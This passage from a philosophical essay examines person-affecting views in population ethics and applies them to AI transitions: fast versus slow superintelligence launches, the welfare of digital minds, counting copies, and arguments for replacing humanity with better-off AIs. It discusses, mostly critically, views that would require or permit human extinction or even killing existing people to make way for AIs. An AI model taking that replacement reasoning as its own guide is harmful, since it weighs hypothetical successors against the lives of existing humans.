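| Separate levers, neither pulled yet | Amy, Bobby, both, or nobody | No |
| Separate levers, left one already pulled | Amy, or both | Yes |

This is the best of the replies because it uses a single rule throughout. The rule forbids planning to pull both levers, whether or not they are tied. It also explains why the last row is different. Pulling both levers creates Amy and prevents Bobby, but once the first has been pulled, pulling the second only prevents Bobby.

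St. Jules compared the case to a puzzle about a hitchhiker stranded in the desert. A driver who can read faces will take the hitchhiker to town only if the hitchhiker is going to pay $100 on arrival. Once in town, a selfish hitchhiker would have no reason to pay, and the driver can tell. The hitchhiker would therefore do well to bind himself in advance to paying. Similarly, if we are going to create Amy, we should first bind ourselves to create Bobby. If we didn't, our mistake was in the past, and we are now free not to create him.

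Thornley answered that the hitchhiker has an obvious reason to bind himself, since it saves his life, whereas binding ourselves to create Bobby does nothing for Amy. If it is better for Bobby, that must be because existing is better for him than never existing. But then it is hard to deny that we ought to create him anyway. Thornley added that we may be unable to bind ourselves, in which case we would face the original question again. St. Jules replied that the reason comes from the wide view itself, on which a plan ending with just Bobby is better for people, in the wide sense, than one ending with just Amy. He accepted that his proposal might make permissibility depend on whether the levers are tied, and did not find this very objectionable.

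A further difficulty is deciding which options count as possible. Suppose a woman is certain that she will decline to create Bobby whatever she does about Amy. If we take her later choice as given, her first choice is between Amy and nobody, so she may create Amy and end up with just Amy without having done anything wrong. If we instead judge her by everything she could do, her plan is wrong from the start, but once she has created Amy she may carry out the rest of it. Someone who sincerely plans to create both and later changes her mind does nothing wrong. Under the rule, then, wrongdoing depends more on a person's state of mind at the first choice than on whether the better-off person is created.

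### Foresight, intention and carelessness

Thornley also considers intermediate views, on which ending with just Amy is wrong only if, when we created her, we foresaw the chance to create Bobby or already intended to decline it. On these views, the government of 2050 would not have acted wrongly if nobody could have predicted the second settlement. Thornley accepts that they are more plausible, but still finds the verdict about the friend hard to believe if she foresaw the choices she would face. He also doubts that intentions affect what we may do, as opposed to how much we are to blame for it. Since these views are wide, the five-step argument applies to them as well.

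Lukas Gloor defended an intermediate view from a different starting point. Gloor doubts that any theory can establish what is objectively best for people who might never exist, and thinks we owe them only a minimum of consideration. If Amy and Bobby didn't know which of them would be at level 1 and which at level 100, but thought existence worth having, they would ask us to create both. If they only wanted to avoid bad lives, they might ask us to create neither. As a compromise, they might settle for just the happier one. Neither would ask for just the person at level 1. Someone who creates only that person, when they could easily have avoided doing so, shows no concern for Amy and Bobby.

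Gloor's example is a 20-year-old who wants a child but knows that in 15 years embryo selection will make much happier children possible. Gloor thinks waiting would be admirable but not required, because it is a lot to ask. If the 20-year-old goes ahead, whether to have a second child 15 years later is a new decision.

This explains the importance of foresight better than the bare rule. But it is inconsistent with Parfit's No-Difference View, since Gloor explicitly denies that creating just Amy is 99 units bad, and instead treats it as a kind of carelessness that a good enough reason can excuse. On Gloor's view, a hasty AI transition would be wrong if taking care required little sacrifice, but perhaps not if it required a large one.

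### Which views the argument reaches

The argument applies to Meacham's view, Thomas's "wide, hard" and "wide, soft" views, and Frick's Selection Requirement. It also applies to Bader's same-number utilitarianism, which ranks creating Bobby above creating Amy but cannot compare either with creating no one. Each of these views is permissive if we apply it to one decision at a time. The argument also applies to Hare's account if that account requires parents to have the healthier of two possible children but never requires them to have a child.

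Thornley lists Parfit (2017) among the defences of wide views, but that paper's Wide Dual Principle is not neutral about adding happy people. On this principle, creating Bobby increases the total benefit by 100 units whether or not Amy exists. If Amy exists, it also raises the average benefit from 1 to 50.5. Someone who accepts the principle, and thinks we must bring about the better outcome when this requires no sacrifice, can agree with step 5 that we must create Bobby, so they face no contradiction. The contradiction returns if they also hold that we may always decline to create happy people but must still choose Bobby over Amy.

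Two arguments by Tomi Francis, which Thornley also presents, favour the kind of ranking that Parfit accepted. The first supposes that 100 people already exist:

- In A, they are at level 40 and nobody else exists.
- In B, they are at level 41, and so are 10 billion extra people.
- In C, they are at level 40 and the 10 billion are at level 100.

B seems better than A, since everyone in A gains and the 10 billion extra people have good lives. C seems better than B, since 100 people lose 1 unit each while the 10 billion gain 59 each. It follows that C is better than A, although C differs from A only in having 10 billion more happy people.

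St. Jules answered this with a method he credits to Partha Dasgupta. We first rule out any option that is worse than another containing the same people, which eliminates B. We then compare the remaining options by how they affect the people who exist either way. Those people are at level 40 in both A and C, so we may choose either. Thornley thought this more plausible as an argument that A is permissible than as an argument that B is not better than A. Meacham's rule gives the same result, since A and C each involve 100 units of harm and B involves 590 billion.

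Francis's second argument concerns the replacement itself. Adam already exists, and we can create either Eve or Steve. In the first outcome, Adam is at 99 and Eve at 100. In the second, Adam is at 100 and Eve at 99. In the third, Adam is at 99 and Steve at 1. The first two are equally good, since they only swap two people's levels. The second is better than the third, because Adam is better off and a much happier person exists in place of Steve. So the first is also better than the third, and they differ only in that Eve exists at 100 instead of Steve at 1. This supports the verdict about the equal-size case without saying that existence benefits anyone. A defender of the narrow principle could reply that outcomes with different people in them are incomparable, so Adam's extra unit does not determine which is better. But that would be hard to accept for someone who wanted a theory about how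 existing people fare.

*It's Good To Create Happy People* (2025), an essay largely inspired by Thornley's post, says the case against person-affecting views is about as good as the case against any view in philosophy. That seems too strong for wide views. Thornley's lever cases show that wide views must treat some apparently irrelevant fact as relevant, but not that the views are inconsistent. In St. Jules's version, the oddity affects only what we may do after an irreversible choice.

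### Anna's division

Thornley's second objection is about what counts as one person. In *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views* (*Ergo*, 2026), he uses a thought experiment from Parfit in which surgeons divide Anna's brain and put each half into an exact replica of her body. The two people who wake up, Lefty and Righty, both have her memories and character, and her stream of consciousness continues into each of them. The table gives the welfare in Anna's life before any division and in each branch after it.

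| Option | Anna | Lefty | Righty | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No division | 80 | None | None | 80 |
| Division A | 70 | 100 | 100 | 270 |
| Division B | 10 | 90 | 10 | 110 |
| Division C | 10 | 60 | 60 | 130 |

Defenders of a person-affecting view have to decide whether Lefty and Righty are extra people, whose good lives give us no reason to create them. If both are extra, only Anna's welfare counts in the choice between no division and division A. On a hard view, the division is then impermissible because it leaves her 10 units worse off.

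But division A seems better for Anna. If only Lefty woke up, she would live 70 units' worth of life and then another 100 as Lefty. It is hard to see how Righty's waking up as well could make her worse off. A view that forbids the division does so for nobody's sake, which person-affecting views were supposed to avoid.

Counting only one of the two as extra would be arbitrary, since they may be exactly alike. We could instead give each half weight, either because each is half-extra or because one of them is extra and there is no fact about which. Thornley objects to half weights using divisions B and C. Division B seems better for Anna than no division, since with Lefty alone she would have 100 units instead of 80. Division C seems better for her than B, because the total is larger and more equally shared. So division C should be better for her than no division. But with half weights, division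 C is worth only 10 + 30 + 30 = 70, and a hard view forbids it.

The remaining possibility is that neither branch is extra, so both count in full. Person-affecting views then face the problems they were meant to avoid. Suppose everyone is starting a life at welfare level 80, and we could immediately divide each person into 81 branches at level 1. If we add up the welfare, we must divide them, which produces a huge population of lives barely worth living. We might also have to create a new happy branch of one person instead of relieving somebody else's suffering.

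Thornley extends this to the long-term future by imagining humans who reproduce by dividing every 70 years, so that every later person continues the life of someone alive now. If 100 quadrillion good branches could follow, the 8 billion people alive now would have to give up nearly everything good in their lives to raise the chance of that future by about 8 in 100 million. (Thornley's own figure is ten times as high, but this is what his population numbers imply.)

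A defender can reply that these are not really sacrifices, since the people who make them get the benefits. Thornley admits that he has no further argument about the long-term case and finds it as implausible as the original. He points out that each branch with a life barely worth living continues someone who could have had a wonderful life, which makes the result worse in one respect than creating strangers. He also accepts that the fault may lie in adding up welfare. But an impersonal view can adopt any better rule that replaces addition, so person-affecting views still have no advantage.

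The reply about who benefits deserves more weight than Thornley gives it. Many people accept narrow principles because they want every sacrifice to benefit someone, and Anna's division is for her own benefit. The argument is most effective against views that treat Lefty and Righty as additional people.

Harm minimization does this in Meacham's version. Anna is matched with herself, so Lefty and Righty go unmatched. Division A therefore does 10 units of harm, and leaving Anna undivided does none. If we treated both branches as part of Anna's life, her peak would be 270, and leaving her undivided would do 190 units of harm. The rule therefore forbids a different option depending on how we describe the same events. Thomas's wide, hard view also forbids division A if the branches are new people, while the wide, soft view permits both options. On Bader's view, the two options are incomparable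 because one contains three people and the other only one. Thornley objects that division A is better for Anna and wonderful for the other two, so a view based on what is good for people should rank it higher.

The objection from division also applies to Parfit's last principle. The total benefit in division C is 130 however we count people, but the benefit to each person is 130 if there is one person and about 43 if there are three. If there is one person, the division is better than leaving Anna at 80 both in total benefit and in benefit to each person. If there are three, it is better only in total benefit. Surgeons can't divide people like this, but copying digital minds would raise the same questions.

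### Kowalczyk on the unimportance of identity

If so much depends on whether Lefty is Anna, we could question whether that fact should matter morally at all. Thornley mentions a short argument that it shouldn't: questions about identity in such cases have no answer to discover, and our obligations cannot depend on an answer we merely stipulate. He has some sympathy with this argument but doesn't rely on it. Kowalczyk's *Persons, Populations, and Value* (2020) defends a similar conclusion at length.

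Kowalczyk begins with an example from Broome. Doctors can save a premature baby, but only by lowering her sister's standard of living. In a second case, the baby does not exist yet, and her parents can have her with the same loss to her sister. The cases are almost identical, except that in the first the baby has already lived very briefly, but many people think that prolonging a life is quite different from creating one. In a starker version, the older child's life must end early for the younger one to exist, and the same pattern of well-being makes up either one life or two.

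Kowalczyk argues that almost any account of personal identity makes it depend on irrelevant surroundings. If only Lefty wakes up, it is natural to say he is Anna. If Righty also wakes up in the next room, many accounts imply that Lefty isn't Anna, although nothing about Lefty or his relation to Anna has changed. Kowalczyk holds that nothing of moral importance can depend on outside facts in this way, and finds the same problem with people who are psychologically like us but live for an extremely long time. Kowalczyk also argues that when a person divides, identity is indeterminate in a deeper way than ordinary vagueness, and so is not a substantive matter at all.

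These arguments help explain what is wrong with the replacement in the equal-size case. If identity doesn't matter, it makes no difference whether the people at level 40 are the same people who could have been at level 80 (the No-Difference View). But the arguments also undermine the special treatment of people who exist in both outcomes, which Meacham's matching and the first of Thomas's three steps rely on. They also cast doubt on neutrality about creating happy people, since we are not neutral about prolonging happy lives. Elsewhere in the thesis, Kowalczyk argues on separate grounds that adding good lives always makes an outcome better.

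According to Kowalczyk, the arguments about identity show at best that value cannot depend on how the stages of people's existence are grouped into lives. It could still depend on the average welfare of those stages, or on how equal they are, as well as on the total. This matters even for Clare, because if her two possible children would differ only in how long they lived, the total of good years would give her a reason to wait, but the average quality of a year would not.

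## Applying the principles to AI transitions

The three test cases leave out the people alive when the choice is made, who may have the most to gain from a hasty transition to superintelligence. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom argues that superintelligence could transform medicine quickly enough to save many people alive today.

His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without superintelligence, the average person has about 40 years left. He assumes that with it, medicine could keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If a launch has a probability x of killing everyone, it still raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true when x is below about 97%.

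When people can wait to launch an AI system while safety research lowers the risk, the best delay in Bostrom's models is often between a few months and a few years. In many of the models, the best strategy is to reach the capability quickly and then pause before full deployment, because safety work would progress fastest once researchers had the actual system to study. Bostrom wrote on the forum LessWrong that he would not endorse the person-affecting stance all things considered, but that it might be one component of a more plausible view.

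### Adding existing people to the test cases

A wide view counts both the people Bostrom considers and the people who come later. To compare the two groups' interests, suppose that the 8 billion people alive now would be at level 60 if the transition were slow and at level 80 if it were fast. As before, the later population would be 10 billion people at level 80 after a slow transition, or different people at level 40 after a fast one. These numbers are only illustrative.

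In the equal-size case, the fast path gives existing people 160 billion more units of welfare, but the people who come later have 400 billion fewer units than the people who would otherwise have existed. In the larger-population case, the fast path leads to 100 billion later people instead of 10 billion.

| View | Equal-size case | Larger-population case |
|---|---|---|
| Only existing people count | Fast | Fast |
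| Total view | Slow, by 240 billion | Fast, by 3,360 billion |
| Harm minimization with counterparts | Slow (160 billion units of harm against 400 billion) | Slow (160 billion against 400 billion) |
| Thomas's wide, hard view | Slow, by 240 billion | Slow, by 240 billion |
| Thomas's wide, soft view | Slow | Either |
| Bader's same-number utilitarianism | Slow, by 240 billion | Not comparable |
| Parfit's Wide Dual Principle | Slow | Depends on the weights |

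Harm minimization and the wide, hard view give the same answer in both columns because neither counts the 90 billion extra people. On either view, the fast path is better only if it gives existing people more than 50 units each, since 8 billion times 50 is 400 billion. The total view has the same threshold in the equal-size case, but in the larger-population case it favours the fast path even if existing people gain nothing.

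The threshold depends heavily on how many people come later. If 100 billion people lived later on either path, at level 80 with delay or level 40 with haste, existing people would have to gain more than 500 units each to justify haste. Matthew Barnett, who posts as MatthewJBar, objects to giving every potential future person significant weight because he argues that, with more than 10²³ of them, the billions alive today would count for almost nothing.

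The wide, hard view only partly protects people alive today from being outweighed by the far future. It protects them when the choice is between a huge happy population and nobody, because it doesn't count the absence of happy people as a loss. But when a huge population will exist either way, a small difference in how well those people live would outweigh almost anything that could happen to us.

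A two-tier view, which gives less weight to existential benefits, offers existing people more protection. If these benefits have half the weight of ordinary ones, the later loss in the equal-size case counts as 200 billion, and the slow path is still better. But a gain of just over 25 units for each existing person would now reverse the verdict. If they gain 20 units each, the slow path is better only if existential benefits have more than 40% of the weight of ordinary ones.

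In the larger-population case, a two-tier view that adds up all the benefits favours the fast path whatever the discount, because both existing people and later people receive more in total. The discount matters in this case only if we first compare equal numbers of later people, as Thomas does.

The example assumes that existing people enjoy the early gains and die before the bad institutions do most of their damage. But if they lived for 1,400 years, as in Bostrom's figures for life extension, they would have to live under those institutions themselves.

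Suppose that a fast transition gives existing people 1,400 years of life at half the normal quality, worth 700 good years. A ten-year delay would lead to lives of full quality, but about 22% of people would die while waiting if the yearly risk of death were one in 40. Average life expectancy would still be about 1,100 good years. Leaving aside the risk that the transition kills everyone, the fast transition is worse for most existing people, so even a narrow person-affecting principle can count against it. The non-identity problem is hardest to avoid when lives are short compared with how long the effects of the choice last.

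### Whether digital successors have welfare

The later population might consist of digital minds, which run on computers. The calculations assume that these minds have welfare. If they feel nothing and have no interests, the fast path in the equal-size case replaces 10 billion people at level 80 with nobody.

On the total view, this is worse than replacing them with people at level 40. The slow path contains 1,280 billion units of welfare and the fast path only 640 billion. But harm minimization and the wide, hard view now require the fast path. They give no weight to the happy people who would never exist on that path, so the only difference that matters is the 160 billion units that existing people gain. The wide, soft view permits either path.

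We can also apply Thomas's method for uncertain outcomes. If the digital minds have a probability p of being conscious and at level 40, the expected shortfall is p × 400 billion. The wide, hard view then favours the slow path only if p is above 40%. So becoming more confident that the AIs would have lives worth living strengthens the case against creating them. This happens because the view is neutral about missing people but requires us to choose the better-off of two populations. The result is seriously odd when we may be unsure whether the successors are people at all.

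In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, Barnett (2024) argues that sophisticated AIs will quite likely be conscious. Many people believe that octopuses and humans are both conscious, although their last common ancestor was a primitive flatworm, so consciousness may have evolved more than once. Barnett adds that most theories explain consciousness by how a system processes information, not by anything unique to biology. The octopus is only limited evidence for AI consciousness, since its brain, like ours, consists of living neurons shaped by natural selection. On a theory that measures welfare by satisfied preferences, though, an AI might have welfare without being conscious.

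### Whether humans and AIs share a welfare scale

Even if digital minds have welfare, a welfare level of 40 has to mean the same for them as for us. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, give several reasons why digital minds might get far more welfare than humans from the same resources. They call such minds super-beneficiaries. A digital mind might think thousands of times faster than a human and so live through thousands of subjective years in one calendar year. Engineers might also design it to feel pleasures as intense as the worst human pains, since evolution had little reason to give us pleasures that strong.

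If we should have measured the later population's welfare by subjective time instead of per calendar year, our numbers could be badly wrong. Suppose the minds at level 40 experience three times as much subjective time as we thought. Their true level is then 120, and the path that seemed to replace better-off people with worse-off ones does the opposite.

Preferences are no easier to compare. In the standard theory of rational choice, multiplying all the numbers that represent someone's preferences by ten doesn't change what that person would choose. We therefore can't use these numbers to compare how strongly two individuals want something. Shulman and Bostrom point out that we could give every agent's preferences equal weight, but a digital thermostat might then count as much as a complex mind.

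Total welfare also depends on the size of the minds. If a mind's welfare grows more slowly than the resources needed to build it, the greatest total comes from vast numbers of tiny minds, and if it grows faster, from a few giant ones. Shulman and Bostrom think it would be a suspicious coincidence if human-sized minds were the most efficient.

The total view doesn't distinguish between a future with a single mind that outweighs humans and one with many minds that outweigh them collectively, as long as the sum is the same. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes Shulman and Bostrom for conflating the two. The distinction is crucial for wide views. A hundred billion minds at level 40 have the same total welfare as one mind at level 4,000 billion. Leaving existing people aside, the wide, hard view forbids us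 to create the hundred billion minds instead of 10 billion humans at level 80. But it requires us to create the one giant mind instead of those humans, because it compares that mind with one average human and ignores the other humans.

### How to count copies

Software is easy to copy, so a digital population might contain many copies of the same mind. Kent (2017), in *Replication Ethics*, asks how we should value a conscious life that is repeated N times, identically or nearly so, in series or in parallel. Shulman and Bostrom note that it may be unclear whether an exact copy is a new person or another instance of the original person.

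Much depends on the answer. Suppose, for example, that we could create either ten different humans with lives at level 50 or one digital mind that runs as 20 identical copies, each with a life at level 40.

| Rule for copies | Digital population | Total view | Harm minimization and the wide, hard view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each copy is a person | 20 people at level 40 | Create the copies (800 against 500) | Create the humans |
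| All the copies are one person, whose welfare counts once | 1 person at level 40 | Create the humans (500 against 40) | Create the humans |
| All the copies are one person, whose welfare adds up | 1 person at level 800 | Create the copies (800 against 500) | Create the copies |

Under the third rule, one of the ten humans has a counterpart at level 800 and so falls 750 units short. The other nine have no counterparts. Harm minimization therefore requires us to create the copies, even though no copy has better experiences than a human. Thornley raised a similar problem using a case in which one person divides into two, but ordinary computers could produce this one.

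Copying can also change a verdict about a whole civilization. Take the equal-size case without existing people, and add 90 billion copies of one contented mind at level 90 to the worse-off population, whose original 10 billion people stay at level 40. If each copy is a person, the average rises from 40 to 85. The wide, hard view then requires us to choose this population over the 10 billion people at level 80. Harm minimization permits this choice, because we can match everyone in the smaller population with a copy. If all the copies are one person at level 90, they hardly affect the comparison, and both views still forbid the replacement.

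Copies of someone who already exists cause a different problem for Meacham's matching. He requires an existing person's counterpart to have exactly the same history up to the choice, but several exact copies could share that history, and only one can be the counterpart. Suppose a digital person would be at level 60 without copying, and copying would leave two continuations, at levels 80 and 30, that are equally good candidates to be that person. The rule about least harm selects the one at level 80 as the counterpart, so the copying harms nobody. The continuation at level 30 might reasonably protest that it remembers being the same person and has lost half its welfare.

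One response is to give copies less weight. *Eigenism* (2026) proposes that near-identical AIs should share the credit for whatever they have in common, so trillions of generic, barely happy AIs would not multiply their moral weight. Shulman and Bostrom mention a political parallel in which someone who duplicates themselves might have to share a single vote with the copies.

Sharing credit among identical copies would prevent anyone from strengthening the case for a future just by copying a happy mind. It is much less plausible for bad lives. If a thousand identical minds were in agony, each would feel all of its own pain, so it is hard to believe that their suffering would matter little more than the agony of one. A rule that shared credit for happiness but counted every miserable copy would avoid this problem but need its own justification. Wide views don't provide one, because we can use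 them to compare people only after we have decided who the people are.

### The argument for better-off successors

The reasoning that condemns a hasty transition can also support replacing humans. If 10 billion AIs could live at level 120 in place of 10 billion humans at level 80, choosing the humans means choosing the worse-off population. The loss is 400 billion units, as in the equal-size case.

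*In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (Shiller 2017) draws this conclusion. Shiller assumes that we will be able to create artificial minds that resemble ours in every morally relevant way we choose, but without our tendencies to cruelty, disease and unfulfillable desire. If their lives would be significantly better than ours and use resources more efficiently, he argues, we should let humanity die out and leave the planet's resources to them. Each human generation could be smaller than the last, and he does not propose killing anyone or barring anyone from having children.

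The argument rests on the principle that we should make the lives of later generations much better whenever this requires comparatively little sacrifice from us, even if doing so changes who will exist. Shiller calls this the Future Beneficence Principle. He doesn't say whether it holds because we should create as many happy people as possible, because whoever exists should be as well off as possible, or for some other reason. A wide person-affecting view could therefore explain it.

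Shiller supports the principle by comparing it with one that most people accept, that we should not benefit ourselves when doing so would harm future generations far more. When our choice determines who will exist, it selects one population or another without raising or lowering anyone's well-being, so we can't separate the two principles by saying that it is wrong to lower well-being but not wrong to fail to raise it. Shiller sees no good reason why we may select the worse-off population to avoid a small loss to ourselves if we should not select it to gain a benefit.

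This is a strong argument against anyone who accepts the No-Difference View. It has less force against someone who thinks that people may refuse to make sacrifices for future generations as long as they don't actively cause damage. Shiller replies that every choice changes the future so much that it is hard to say which future is the normal one that an act departs from.

In the numerical example, harm minimization and the wide, hard view allow existing people to keep humanity going only if replacement would make each of them lose at least 50 units. Without a rule against killing, the views can even support violence. Suppose killing the 8 billion people alive now would lower each of them from level 60 to level 30, but would allow 10 billion AIs at level 120 to exist instead of 10 billion humans at level 80. The victims would lose 240 billion units in total and the later population would be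 400 billion better off, so both views require the killing. *Repugnance and replacement* notes that many person-affecting views, as well as impersonal ones, endorse this kind of involuntary replacement in principle. The exceptions it lists include presentism, which counts only people who exist now, and some views that count only people who will exist whatever we choose.

Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, divides views about extinction into three groups. On equivalence views, extinction is bad only to the extent that the process of dying out is bad. Further-loss views add that the absence of humanity would itself involve a loss, and pro-extinctionist views hold that this absence would be better. Which group the wide, hard view fits depends on who, if anyone, replaces humanity. If nobody does, only the harm to existing people counts. If the successors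 are worse off, there is a further loss, and if they are better off, that is a reason in favour of extinction.

### Whether equally happy AIs would be a loss

Barnett argues that, for a total utilitarian, replacement by AIs would not be as bad as an empty universe, because what matters is whether the AIs' lives go well. He thinks it is unclear whether AIs that shared human preferences would create more welfare than AIs that did not, because most humans are not utilitarians. They want, for example, to preserve natural habitats that might otherwise hold vast numbers of conscious machines.

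He also examines two other moral views. One, on which the human species matters for its own sake, supports both alignment work and long delays, but he rejects it as speciesist. The other, which gives most weight to people alive now, supports alignment work but not long delays. He thinks delay is probably bad for those people if the chance of extinction is below about one in three.

A wide view agrees with the first of these views that species is irrelevant, but it differs from all of them. If 10 billion AIs at welfare level 80 replaced 10 billion future humans at the same level, neither population would be worse than the other. Any objection to the replacement would have to concern what happened to existing people, or something other than welfare.

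One reader replied to Barnett that even total utilitarians should want to keep humans in control for now, since humans could still create very different AIs later if it turned out that those AIs would have wonderful lives. Barnett answered that waiting is not neutral, because existing people would die of old age in the meantime and be replaced by new humans, and that the argument assumes human values are special. Another reader agreed with him that keeping the option to create AIs later is valuable only if humans would use it well. But even if new generations replace existing people, humans who keep control can still hand the world to AIs later, while a handover that led to human extinction could not be undone. That is a good reason to wait while we don't know how well off the AIs would be, provided that the delay doesn't harm existing people too much.

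AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026) claims that a large fraction of people involved in AI development lean towards utilitarianism, and warns that some might risk human extinction to fill the cosmos with blissful AIs. The danger would remain if these people held a wide person-affecting view instead and believed that the AIs would be better off than we are.

### Ways to resist replacement

A defender of a wide view could limit who counts as a counterpart. If we match humans only with other humans, as in Thomas's reply to the horse example, nobody falls short when humans at level 80 exist instead of AIs at level 120. But nobody falls short when AIs at level 40 exist instead of humans at level 80 either. The restriction removes the duty to let better-off AIs replace humans, but it also removes the objection to letting worse-off AIs replace them.

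Meacham's counterpart relation need not be mutual, so we could give AIs human counterparts without giving humans AI counterparts. This would forbid creating the worse-off AIs and still permit creating the humans. But it would also build a preference for humans into the matching, and that preference is what needs defending.

*Why I am not a successionist* defends such a preference. It concedes that a definition of moral value requiring biological humans would be hard to justify, and appeals instead to partiality towards one's own kind, much like the partiality people feel towards their families. This avoids the claim that human happiness is objectively better, but it is less clear how much partiality can justify. If we count human welfare one and a half times, humans at level 80 count as much as AIs at level 120, but the same weighting would not favour humans over super-beneficiaries whose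 lives are hundreds of times better.

Shulman and Bostrom warn that people have used similar appeals to justify oppressing other human groups. They add that if we may favour members of our own communities, AIs that work alongside us might count as members more than humans on the other side of the world do.

One could also argue that human life has a value that welfare doesn't measure. On diversity, Shiller replies that artificial minds could be more varied than humans, and that a small human community would be enough to preserve the species. He dismisses naturalness as an ad hoc choice of virtue. Neither reply rules out the view that our history and relationships matter to us because they are ours, but that view again relies on partiality.

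A defender can also accept much of the argument but deny that it requires humanity to disappear. Shulman and Bostrom compare three options: giving all resources to humans, giving them all to super-beneficiaries, and a compromise in which humans keep 0.01% and super-beneficiaries get the rest. They estimate that the compromise would be about 99.99% as good as the best outcome by total utilitarian standards, and perhaps more than 90% as good from an ordinary human perspective, because advanced technology would make even a tiny share enormously valuable.

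Wide views also favour a small human population over none, unless keeping even a few humans would mean a large loss of welfare elsewhere. Suppose that one in every 10,000 members of the later population is a human at level 80 and the rest are AIs at level 120. Compared with a population of AIs alone, having 1 million humans at a level 40 units lower means a loss of 40 million units. The gains to the 8 billion people alive now would outweigh this loss if humanity's survival made each of them better off by just over 0.005 units. Most people would surely gain more than that from knowing that their families could continue.

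Such a compromise might not last. Even if a wide view treats creating extra happy AIs as optional, it must count their welfare once they exist. If some resource would then give a human 1 unit of welfare or an AI 10, harm minimization requires us to give it to the AI, and the same reasoning applies to the next resource. Shulman and Bostrom cite Nicholas Agar's argument that this is a reason not to create such beings. People who want to keep a share for humanity therefore need to establish, before they create the AIs, a right to that share that later gains in welfare cannot override.
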